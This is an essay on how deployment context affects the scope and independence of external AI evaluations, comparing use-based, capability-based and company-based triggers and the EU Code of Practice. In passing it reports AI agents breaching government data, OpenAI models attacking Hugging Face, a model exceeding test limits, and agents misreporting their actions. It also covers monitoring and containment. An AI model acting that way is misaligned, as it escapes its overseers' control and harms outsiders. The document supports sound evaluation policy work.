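# How deployment context shapes the scope and independence of external evaluations of AI systems

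## What is an external evaluation, and what is a deployment context?

An external evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a test or review by an organisation that neither built the system nor deploys it, whoever pays for the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of models and systems to establish their safety properties, capabilities and risks. The usual methods are benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), red-teaming (trying to make the system misbehave) and risk assessments for a particular field, such as medicine.

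Companies also test their own products. They know those products best, but they also profit from a good result. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a company's statements about its system may draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders can be free of that conflict of interest but often cannot see enough to judge the risk.

A deployment context is the setting in which people use an AI system. It includes who the users are, how they reach the system, what it is for, what it may do, and whom its outputs affect. Context matters to evaluators because developers now sell general-purpose models. The same model can be used in a programmer's editor, an airline's support chat and a bank's credit desk, and a good result in one setting may be weak evidence of how the model will perform in another.

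### Model and system

The model is the trained network, which takes in text (or images, or sound) and produces more of it. The system is the product a company builds on the model by adding instructions, an interface, and filters on inputs and outputs. Often the system also uses retrieval, which means it searches the company's documents and bases its answers on them. More ambitious systems add tools that let the model take actions, and some run several models that work together.

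In *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) shows why the distinction matters using the example of hallucination, a model's tendency to state invented things as fact. A general-purpose model that hallucinates might state a false historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot might cite a refund policy that the company never had. If the chatbot can also take actions, it may process the wrong refund, or tell the customer that it has issued one when it has not.

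An evaluator needs different information to catch each of these errors. A list of history questions with known answers will expose the false fact. To recognise the invented policy, the evaluator needs the real policy. To catch the wrong refund, the evaluator has to compare the payment records after the conversation with what the chatbot told the customer. Singapore AISI recommends that evaluators of agents (systems that take actions over several steps) check the resulting state of files and databases, and whether the agent's account of its actions matches what it did.

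For the same reason, the institute argues against relying on public leaderboards. A model may score well on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond or SWE-bench Verified, which are standard tests of knowledge, science and programming, and still fail once a company deploys it with its own data, filters and long conversations. The institute offers this as practical guidance and gives no figures for how often it happens, so it supports testing the deployed system but can't be used to estimate how wrong a leaderboard will be.

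Brundage and colleagues call the general mistake an abstraction error, which means reaching a wrong conclusion about a whole by examining only a part, such as one component in isolation. They would take the point further than Singapore AISI does, because a system also depends on hardware and on the organisation that manages it, and a weakness in either can cause harm that no test of the software would reveal.

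Usually one company, the developer, trains the model and another, the deployer, puts a system built on it to use, though one company can do both. The distinction is not sharp in practice. Brundage and colleagues count a company as a developer if it significantly extends a model's abilities, for instance by adding tools, even if another company did the original training.

An evaluator needs information from both sides of that line. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes upstream information, which the developer holds about how the model was built (training data, test protocols, known error rates), from downstream information about its use (operating logs, complaints, incident records, how staff supervise the system). Deployers rarely have the upstream information. Downstream information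 often does not exist because nobody collects it, and Kalkar and colleagues find that this tends to be true even when a developer deploys its own system.

### The parts of a deployment context

The surface is the channel through which people reach the system and through which it acts, such as a chat window, a code editor, a programming interface (API) or an unattended agent. People reach Anthropic's model Claude, for example, through a website, an API and other firms' products, such as the code editor Cursor. For *FLARE-AI*, a project to standardise the reporting of AI flaws, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations and surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. Developers told them that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location. Most of the reporting systems ask only for the model's name, or leave the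 rest to an open text box.

The user population is the set of people who use the system, and an evaluator describes it by their number, skill, vulnerability and likely intent. A tool for a firm's staff has a few kinds of users, most of them cooperative, while a public chat system is open to anyone, including people who want to break it. A test that contains only polite, well-formed questions will not show how the system responds to those people.

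Permissions are what the system may read and what it may change without asking. Purpose is the job that the deployer gives it. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of an employer that uses one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, where only the screening may warrant an outside evaluation. Two years earlier, in *AI System Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended mandatory audits for high-risk systems but conceded that it is hard to designate a system as high-risk apart from a specific use.

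Affected people are those who bear the consequences of a system's outputs, and they are often not its users. For example, a job applicant does not operate the screening tool and may not know it exists.

### One model in four deployments

Suppose that a developer trains one general model, and that it ends up in four places.

- (a) A coding assistant. A software firm gives the model to its engineers inside their code editor, where it reads the firm's code, edits it and runs commands. If it introduces a security hole that no reviewer notices, the firm's customers suffer along with the firm.
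- (b) An airline's support agent. Anyone can open the airline's public chat, from a stranded passenger to someone fishing for free flights, and the agent can look up bookings, change them and issue refunds. Passengers who trust a wrong answer lose money or miss a flight, and the airline pays when somebody talks the agent into a refund it should have refused.
- (c) A bank's credit-analysis tool. Trained analysts use it to read an applicant's accounts and draft a recommendation; it moves no money, and an analyst signs each decision. If it misreads the accounts, a sound applicant may lose a loan, or the bank may make a bad one.
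- (d) A research agent inside the developer. The company's own researchers hand the model a problem and leave it to work for days, writing code and running experiments on the company's computers. A failure can spoil the research or damage those computers, and it can hurt outsiders if the agent gets beyond them.

The last danger has already occurred. Kalkar and colleagues' list of AI agent breaches in 2026 includes agents that hacked into government data and agents that swarmed into external software repositories. The research agent is still relevant even though it has no outside customers. Brundage and colleagues treat a system as deployed when a company makes it available for direct, economically relevant use by anyone inside or outside the company, and they want auditors to examine such internal deployment too.

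The four cases differ in ways that a single risk scale would not capture. The bank's tool has the fewest permissions, but a refused business loan can do more harm than a mistaken refund. The airline system's users are mostly also the people it can harm, so their complaints will reveal many failures. Loan applicants never see the bank's tool, so they have little chance to complain about it. The research agent's developer is also its deployer, so an outsider depends on one company for both upstream and downstream information.

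### Who does the evaluating

The airline's own staff can test the support agent before launch, the airline can hire a security firm to attack it, or a university researcher with no tie to the airline can open the chat and start probing. Longpre and colleagues place these on a spectrum of independence and call them first-party (in-house), second-party (contracted) and third-party (independent) evaluation. They credit third-party evaluation with several advantages: there are far more potential evaluators outside a company than within it, they bring perspectives the company lacks, they have no stake in the result, and they can react quickly when a new problem appears. However, the university researcher does not get the airline's logs or the developer's test records.

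Industry uses "third-party" more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading AI developers, describes "third-party assessments" that its member firms implement to confirm their safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement their own expertise. Longpre and colleagues would call such an assessment second-party when the firm commissions it. Governments also favour the broader usage. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, was until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

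Labelling a report "third-party" establishes little more than that someone other than the developer did the work. Adan and colleagues set a stricter standard for *independent* evaluation. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and to communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers and model access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time.

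Adan and colleagues open with a case that shows an evaluator can take part in an evaluation without controlling it. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, and were credited as co-authors of the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model. They note that this does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. Independence is a matter of degree, and an evaluator can have a good deal of it in writing the test questions while having very little control over the equipment needed to run them.

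### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use "evaluation", "verification", "assessment" and "audit" interchangeably, which causes trouble when a law or contract demands one of them. Brundage and colleagues offer the most usable definitions. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that operates it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An assessment is anything that involves evaluation, verification or both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards.

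Measuring how often the airline's support agent invents a policy is evaluation. If the airline claims that a human approves every refund above a certain limit, checking that claim against the refund records is verification. An auditor would do some of both, and would also ask who set the limit, who can change it, what happened after past failures, and whether all this meets a stated standard.

That last requirement has been contentious. When NTIA asked for public comments, respondents disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before there were agreed criteria for every aspect of a system, and some warned of rote checklists and "audit-washing". NTIA's own minimum was that an audit should be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations, and about the controls around it. But validating a claim is of little use if the claim itself is weak. Brundage and colleagues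 give the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before launch. It would pass verification easily, so they want auditors to apply outside standards as well.

Kalkar and colleagues use "verification" to mean something closer to an audit than to the checking of a single claim, since it includes testing a system and reporting its limitations. They write about independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a state would license to check AI systems against set criteria. The "frontier AI auditing" that Brundage and colleagues propose covers only companies that develop the most capable models. It would apply to the developer that trained the common model and runs the research agent, but not to the airline or the bank, for which they foresee separate assessments suited to the sector and the deployment.

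### The evaluation boundary

Whatever an evaluator finds holds for some version of a system, in some use, under some conditions. The evaluation boundary is the statement of what those are. Kalkar and colleagues would have the evaluator's record specify at least the following:

- the system or service under assessment, with its version, its components and the other software that matters to it;
- its stated purpose, the uses it permits and excludes, and its operating environment;
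- the users, the operators, the people it may affect, and which decisions belong to a human;
- the data inputs, the outputs, and the outside tools and systems that materially influence the results;
- the controls, oversight and constraints that the finding takes into account;
- whatever the evaluator left out, and how each omission limits the conclusion.

This is a proposal for how licensed evaluators should work, and most of the institutions that would enforce it do not exist yet, but it is still a useful checklist for reading any evaluation. Suppose an evaluator finds the bank's tool accurate enough for small-business loans when a trained analyst signs each decision. If the bank then lets the tool approve the smallest loans by itself, it has removed the human decision in the third item, and the finding no longer applies to the bank's use of the tool. If the developer replaces the underlying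 model, the first item has changed, even though the analysts may see the same screen.

Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at the leading laboratories. They argue that an evaluation of one version needs review whenever an updated version is deployed. Brundage and colleagues propose giving each audit conclusion a validity period and withdrawing it automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold.

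Kalkar and colleagues conclude that a finding should attach to a defined service or decision process, never to a developer, model family or brand in the abstract. It also should not transfer automatically to another setting, workflow, customer base, jurisdiction, user population or consequential use. Because this rules out only automatic transfer, someone can still argue that a result carries over, but that person bears the burden of proof.

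An evaluator can also describe a test's boundary honestly but draw it too narrowly. An evaluator who tests the airline's agent only in English, only on questions about baggage and with the refund tool switched off may report an accurate result, but the test's coverage would be poor. Coverage is the share of the deployment's relevant risks, users and conditions that the evaluator tested. The sixth item on the list lets a reader see this limitation. As a further safeguard, Kalkar and colleagues say the evaluator should write down the question, the system version, the intended use, the affected populations and the methods before testing begins, and then document and justify every later change.

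## When does a deployment need an outside evaluator?

Somebody has to decide that a deployment warrants an outside evaluator before the evaluator can write down the question and the intended use. Outside evaluation takes money and staff time, and few people are qualified to do it. The main proposals differ on whether the trigger should be how people use the system, what the model can do, or which company built it.

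A rule about use requires a separate decision for each of the four deployments. A rule about capabilities leads to the same decision for all four, because they share a model. A rule about companies covers the developer and its research agent but not the airline or the bank.

### Deciding by use

Kalkar and colleagues say that anyone considering a contract with an independent verification organisation (IVO) should first ask whether the AI tool needs evaluation in its specific use and, if so, whether an IVO has to do it. They argue that the answers depend on the deployment context as well as the model. In their example, an employer might need an outside evaluation to use a model for screening job applicants, but not to use the same model for drafting emails.

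Someone who uses a model to draft emails reads each one before sending it, and can apologise for a clumsy one. A screening tool may reject a job applicant whose application no person ever reads. The applicant loses the chance of a job and has nobody to ask for a second look, and the tool may repeat the error for every similar applicant. This difference lasts only while a person reads the drafts. If the employer lets the model send rejection letters by itself, that is a different use, even if it is still called "drafting emails".

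Kalkar and colleagues name the criteria for deciding but set no levels for them. Applied to the running examples, they come to roughly this:

- **Severity and reversibility of harm.** How bad could the harm be, and can anyone undo it? The airline can pay back a wrong charge. A software firm whose code leaks its customers' medical records can fix the code, but it cannot get the records back.
- **Sensitive data.** This covers information that does damage if it gets out or if someone misuses it, such as an applicant's bank statements. A tool can raise this concern even if all its answers are right.
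- **Autonomy.** How much does the system do before a person looks? The bank's tool writes a draft and stops, while the research agent may work for days.
- **Scale or vulnerability of the people affected.** The "or" matters, because a system that reaches only a few hundred people may still qualify if they are children. Kalkar and colleagues' own example is a school tutor built on a general model, which they would have an IVO with competence in both AI and education evaluate.
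- **Contestability.** Can a person find out about a decision, challenge it, and get someone to change it? A passenger knows when the airline has refused a refund. A loan applicant may know only that the bank said no.
- **Existing oversight.** Can a body that already supervises the deployment assess the system independently? A regulator with full authority over a bank but no staff able to test a language model would not meet this criterion.

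The ratings have no weights and no cut-off, so two lawmakers could give the bank's tool the same ratings and still disagree about whether it needs an outside evaluator.

Existing oversight mostly affects who should evaluate a system. A use can be risky enough to need evaluation without needing an outside evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues accept that a developer's internal testing, or proof that it complies with its sector's rules, is sometimes enough. They have a practical reason to separate whether a use needs evaluation from who should do it. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) collects US commenters' objections to mandatory audits, including the lack of standards, the burden on small businesses, and the possibility that audits would be imposed without regard to risk. Some commenters wanted the government to require internal impact assessments for high-risk systems instead. One business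 group put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while another commenter thought costs modest relative to the overall cost of development. That comparison suits a company that trains models, but an airline that licenses one has no such development budget, so a rule that covers deployers has to be more selective about when it requires an audit. NTIA itself favoured requiring independent evaluation "where warranted", as a check on false claims.

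Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set the criteria and evaluators only to apply them. An evaluator who also chose which risks matter could be accused of pushing an ideology, and would have a commercial interest in finding more systems that need evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues support their criteria with a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones, whose respondents found IVOs useful mainly where harm is severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight falls short. The respondents rated a mix of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms. The survey is evidence that the criteria appeal to the people asked, but it could not establish whether the criteria identify the deployments that go on to cause harm.

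The main weakness of a use-based trigger is that it relies on the declared use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that anyone managing the risks of general-purpose systems must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. They find the methods for doing so immature, particularly because what these systems can do depends on the prompt, the connected tools and the other software around them. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The airline would declare that its chatbot answers questions about bookings and issues refunds, but it probably would not mention that a visitor might try to use it to write phishing emails.

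This problem is smaller once an evaluation is under way. Kalkar and colleagues' record of the evaluation boundary covers excluded uses as well as permitted ones, and they expect evaluation teams to include people skilled in adversarial testing. So the objection applies mainly to the decision to call in an evaluator, which comes before any tester has looked for misuse.

People outside the developer may not know about an internal deployment, and no customer or regulator has a reason to ask. The criteria work well enough for the research agent, which scores high on autonomy and possible severity. But a use-based rule would have to require developers to disclose their internal uses before anyone could apply the criteria to those uses.

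### Deciding by what the model can do

The leading developers mostly set thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities and act when a model crosses one, regardless of which product uses the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. "High" means the model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" means it creates a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach Critical is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help.

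When a model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour for large-scale internal deployment. At the Critical threshold, it requires safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. In September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.

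These thresholds address the misuse objection fairly well. A model that can write working exploits has that ability in the airline's chat window as well as in the code editor, and the airline cannot test for it. One good evaluation of the underlying model could inform everyone who builds on it.

But the framework's thresholds trigger safeguards, not outside evaluations. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, company leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. When OpenAI assesses which capabilities to track, it takes feedback from academics, independent experts and government "where appropriate". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. It names the same two internal bodies and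 says that determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

OpenAI uses outside testers, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls their role critical. It describes their work as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safety mitigations. But a company can value outside testers in this way and still decide case by case whether to invite them.

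Such discretion is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best was 34%. Most companies attached phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions such as pausing development, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company with a vague framework may still commission serious outside tests, but an outsider cannot tell in advance when it will.

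The trigger can also change. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). There may be good reasons to revise a document from 2025, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened earlier commitments without clear justification. They also found that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or retreating from them.

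#### What the outside tester is for

The Frontier Model Forum describes three purposes that a third-party assessment of a model can serve.

*Confirmation* means checking the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun the developer's tests, review whether they measure the right thing, or examine the reasoning that connects the results to a safety claim. For instance, a test meant to measure the ability to make a biological weapon might instead measure general knowledge of microbiology. *Robustness* means testing the same safety claims with different methods that the assessor chooses. It includes adversarial testing, in which assessors try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. *Supplementation* means adding expertise or capacity that the developer lacks, such as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test for the internal team to use.

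Only confirmation and robustness involve an outside check of the developer's claims. Under supplementation, the specialist works more like a consultant, so a report's mention of this kind of "third-party" involvement is little evidence that anyone outside the developer agreed with the conclusion. The Forum also counts internal assessors under robustness if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests.

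According to the Forum, how much of each a developer needs depends on how close the model is to a capability threshold, the deployment context, the expertise available in-house and the risks of concern. Targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, while a model that approaches or exceeds one might also benefit from robustness testing. The Forum presents this as a description of its members' current and emerging practices, to use "where appropriate", not as a standard.

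This arrangement is partly circular, because the developer's own tests usually establish how close the model is to the threshold, and that determines how thoroughly outsiders examine it. If those tests underestimate the model, the developer will conclude that it needs only light confirmation, when a different method would be most useful. The Forum's advice to replicate results near a threshold helps when a test is slightly wrong, but it helps less when a test is badly wrong, because the result may be far from the threshold.

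#### The harms below the threshold

Capability thresholds also don't cover most of the harms that the airline's passengers and the bank's applicants could suffer. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks a risk only if the risk is also "net new", meaning that the harm could not have been caused in the same way with the tools of around 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Even ten thousand wrongly refused loans would fail these tests, since banks could misjudge applicants long before they had language models.

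OpenAI chose the high bar deliberately and says that its other safety work covers lesser harms. A framework for catastrophic risks can reasonably be limited to those risks, but it is a problem if a capability threshold is the only trigger for outside evaluation. OpenAI arranged external assessments of its model GPT-5 in areas including long-horizon autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity, but a bank could learn almost nothing from the results about whether the model misreads balance sheets.

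Capability may even be a poor guide to risk in such a case. A bank might well choose an older model to save money, and that model might misread more accounts than the newest one despite never having come near a capability threshold.

More broadly, Kalkar and colleagues think that current proposals confuse who gets evaluated with whose decisions the evidence should support. In a survey they cite, 91% of North American respondents said that their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Those organisations need to know what happens when they use a tool in their own work. An evaluation field built around thresholds could answer developers' questions very well but produce little evidence that is useful to anyone else. The survey figure does not show how many of these uses are risky enough to need an outside evaluator, and under Kalkar and colleagues' own criteria, many would not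 be.

### Deciding by company

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing every company that develops frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The audits would cover the whole organisation, because harm can arise even when a model never becomes part of an external product.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that this incident and the early evidence about Astra added urgency to the company's work on monitoring and containment at all stages of training. By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) as the only means of containment, and it was monitoring every internal deployment that uses tools. An evaluator who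 looked only at OpenAI's public products would have had no reason to examine any of this.

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an evaluator can be right about one part of a company and wrong about its overall risk:

1. The evaluator examines the best-behaved system. A developer has many versions of its models, and an internal tool may have wider permissions than the flagship product.
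2. The configuration changes. The model stays the same, but the company connects a new tool or relaxes a filter after the evaluation.
3. Safe parts make an unsafe whole. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single chat and still contribute to the same harm when an agent chains many small steps together. It can also go the other way, since strong controls can keep a worrying model at low risk.
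4. The company guards the wrong door. Its public interface may be secure while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, sit on a poorly protected server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the product's safeguards.

For the last of these mistakes, they note that at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen. For the others, they mostly argue from how the technology works and do not measure how often evaluators make each one.

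Their auditors would therefore examine computing hardware and governance along with models and systems. Records of a company's computer use could reveal a large training run or an internal deployment that it never announced. Interviews could show whether staff follow the written safety policy. The appropriate depth of such an audit depends on the assurance level, which also raises questions about what auditors can access.

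The company-based approach still needs a threshold for deciding which companies it covers. Brundage and colleagues prefer to measure capability directly, though they acknowledge that regulators more often use computing power, revenue or spending, which are easier to administer. These proxies become less accurate over time. Early rules, for example, counted the computing power used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Developers have since come to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage, and on extra computation while the model runs, so the old measure captures less of what makes a model capable. Measuring capability with general benchmarks can also miss dangerous models, such as a specialised biology model that scores poorly on them. In practice, the company-based and model-based approaches start with a similar test of who is at the frontier,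 but they differ in how much of the company the outside evaluator can then examine.

Even a thorough audit of the developer reveals little about one customer's system. It cannot show whether the airline's agent states the refund policy correctly, or whether the bank's analysts catch the tool's mistakes. Brundage and colleagues accept this and therefore foresee separate assessments for deployers.

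They argue for starting with the developer because one improvement in a frontier system benefits many applications built on it. They also say that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model or system. That seems right for some claims and too strong for others. The bank cannot rule out a hidden flaw in the model's training by testing its own tool. But it can measure how often the tool misreads a set of real accounts, and that measurement is credible whether or not anyone has audited the model.

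Outside evaluation can have more than one trigger. Kalkar and colleagues themselves say that verification can apply to a model before release, to a product built on it, to a deployment in a specific setting, and to the system in use. The dispute is over where scarce evaluators should go first, and lawmakers have already begun to choose.

### When the users change but the capability does not

OpenAI's two most capable cybersecurity releases show how much depends on who the users are. OpenAI prepared Astra, a general-purpose model, for release with stronger safeguards. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, it also released a model built to find and exploit security flaws on 5 November 2026, but only to a small group of vetted customers. They belong to Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access tier for authorised security work such as penetration testing,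 in which a company pays experts to break into its systems. Both models are rated Critical in cybersecurity, so a capability threshold does not distinguish between them.

An outside evaluator would have to ask different questions about Astra and GPT-6 Cyber. The Frontier Model Forum advises that adversarial testing of a model with limited distribution should emphasise sophisticated attackers who will put in a lot of effort. For a widely deployed model, testers must also consider what unskilled people can achieve through persistence. With Astra, then, the evaluator needs to know whether the safeguards hold when very many people try to get around them. GPT-6 Cyber is meant to help write exploits, so a refusal may be a fault. The evaluator would want to examine how OpenAI vets customers, whether customers stay within their authorised work, and what happens if someone steals a customer's account.

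Restricting access to a model does not reduce the possible harm. According to OpenAI figures published by CNA, the company's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity, and it helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI is selling the model, but if its figures are even roughly right, a misused account could put anyone who runs that software at risk, however few customers OpenAI admits.

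This exposes a gap in Kalkar and colleagues' criteria, which cover the people affected by a system but not, at least directly, the skill or intent of its users. Users do appear in the record of the evaluation boundary, but that record comes after the decision about whether to evaluate. A lawmaker who adopted the criteria unchanged might rate Astra and GPT-6 Cyber almost the same, so it would help to add a question about who can get access.

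The test conditions also have to match the users. OpenAI says some outside cyber evaluations run with lowered safeguards because they aim to measure the model's underlying capability. Such a test can help show whether a model has crossed a threshold, but not whether a stranger could get the same help from the public version. Outside evaluations of very capable models also carry some risk, which is one more reason to be clear about their purpose. Two of OpenAI's external testing partners identified incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended limits of the test.

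### Rating the four deployments

The table applies Kalkar and colleagues' criteria to the running examples. The ratings are illustrative judgements about imaginary deployments, and no regulator or evaluator has endorsed them. "High" means the criterion gives a strong reason to evaluate.

| Criterion | (a) Coding assistant | (b) Airline support agent | (c) Bank credit tool | (d) Internal research agent |
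|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Medium; high if the software runs something critical | Low to medium: lost money, a missed flight | High: a sound business may lose its loan | High: the agent could attack outside computers |
| Difficulty of undoing it | Medium: the firm can patch code but not recall leaked data | Low: the airline can usually refund or rebook | Medium: the bank can reconsider, perhaps too late | High once the agent gets out |
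| Sensitive data | Medium: private code, sometimes passwords | Medium: travel and payment details | High: full financial records | High: unreleased models and research |
| Autonomy | Medium: it runs commands, engineers review the code | Medium to high: it changes bookings and pays refunds | Low: an analyst signs each decision | High: it works for days |
| Scale or vulnerability of people affected | Medium: few users, possibly many customers | High: many passengers, some of them stranded | Medium: fewer people, who may depend on the loan | Uncertain: nobody outside in normal use, many in a bad failure |
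| Difficulty of contesting | Medium: customers rarely see the code | Low: passengers know the outcome and can complain | High: applicants never see the tool | High: outsiders do not know that the agent exists |
| Weakness of existing oversight | Medium: security reviewers can test the code | Medium: complaints bodies act after the harm | Low to medium: supervisors exist but may not test the tool | High: the developer mostly oversees itself |
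| Does this use need evaluation? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does an outsider have to do it? | Depends on what the software is for | Probably, for errors that cost passengers money | Yes, unless a supervisor can test the tool itself | Yes |

Counting the "high" ratings is a poor way to decide which deployments need an outside evaluator. The bank's tool has the lowest autonomy of the four, yet it needs one more than the coding assistant in an ordinary software firm does. The analyst's signature offers some protection, but an applicant cannot find out whether the analyst read the accounts or simply accepted the draft.

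Whether the airline needs an outside evaluator is less clear because its incentives are mixed. It loses money when someone talks the agent into an undeserved refund, so it has good reason to test for that itself. But it keeps the money when the agent wrongly denies a refund, so an outside evaluator with a limited budget would do better to start with the denials.

Whether a coding assistant needs an outside evaluator depends mostly on what it is used to build, which a description of the tool leaves out. A firm that makes a restaurant-booking app can probably rely on its own reviewers and an occasional security test. If the same engineers use the same assistant to write software for insulin pumps, the severity rating rises, and the firm may need an outside evaluator.

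The case for an outside evaluator is clearest for the research agent, but a use-based rule is least likely to reach that deployment because only the people running it could report it. A capability threshold might bring in outsiders to test the agent's model. To examine the agent with its actual permissions on the developer's own computers, they would need something closer to the company-wide access that Brundage and colleagues propose.

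## What does the law require, and does it look at the model or at its use?

Where lawmakers in Europe and the United States have sought outside evaluation of AI, they have mostly targeted the companies that train the most capable models. They more often let companies assess their own uses of those models, even uses that can lead to someone losing a job or being denied a loan. For example, the bank's credit tool is a strong candidate for outside evaluation under the criteria that Kalkar and colleagues propose, but none of the AI laws below requires it, although financial supervisors have their own rules on how banks validate models.

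### The EU's rule for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI models separately from their uses. Its strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those whose advanced capabilities could cause significant damage across the EU market. In 2025, Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Every signatory must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

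Appendix 3.5 requires a signatory to have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for the systemic risk in question, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in that risk, model evaluation experience and adequate information security. The signatory must give them enough access, information, computing power and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The signatory must also tell the EU's AI Office, which supervises these rules, whether and how the evaluators' input affected its decision to go ahead.

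A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot appoint one. To claim that a model is similarly safe, the developer must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- It foresees no materially different scenario in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
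- Nothing known about the new model's design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially.

A change in deployment context can make another outside evaluation necessary even when the model's abilities stay the same. If the developer of the common model releases a cheaper version that scores slightly lower on every test, the developer could probably skip the outside evaluation. But if it releases the same model with permission to work for days on the open internet, the exemption would be hard to justify. The benchmark scores might not change, but the wider permissions could open a new route to a cyberattack.

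The reference model must either have completed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication. An older model can therefore serve as the reference even if no external evaluator has tested it, provided that the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. This weakness is limited because the exempted model can be at most marginally more capable than one already on the market. The bigger weakness is that the developer compares the two models itself. It has to justify the result to the AI Office, but the exemption removes the external evaluator who might have disagreed.

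A developer can be excused for failing to find a qualified evaluator only if it started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. If it still appoints nobody, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. An exemption like this is reasonable for now because, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. But the developer decides whether a candidate is qualified, and it saves time and trouble if the search fails.

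After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

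#### How far the model rule takes account of use

The Code of Practice covers models, not the systems that companies build on them. Signatories must still consider the software and tools that others are likely to connect to the model, and must test it in ways that match its expected use. An evaluator who studies cyberattacks should therefore let the shared model run commands during testing, much as the coding assistant can. The evaluator has no reason to check whether the airline's agent knows the refund policy, because a wrong refund is not a systemic risk.

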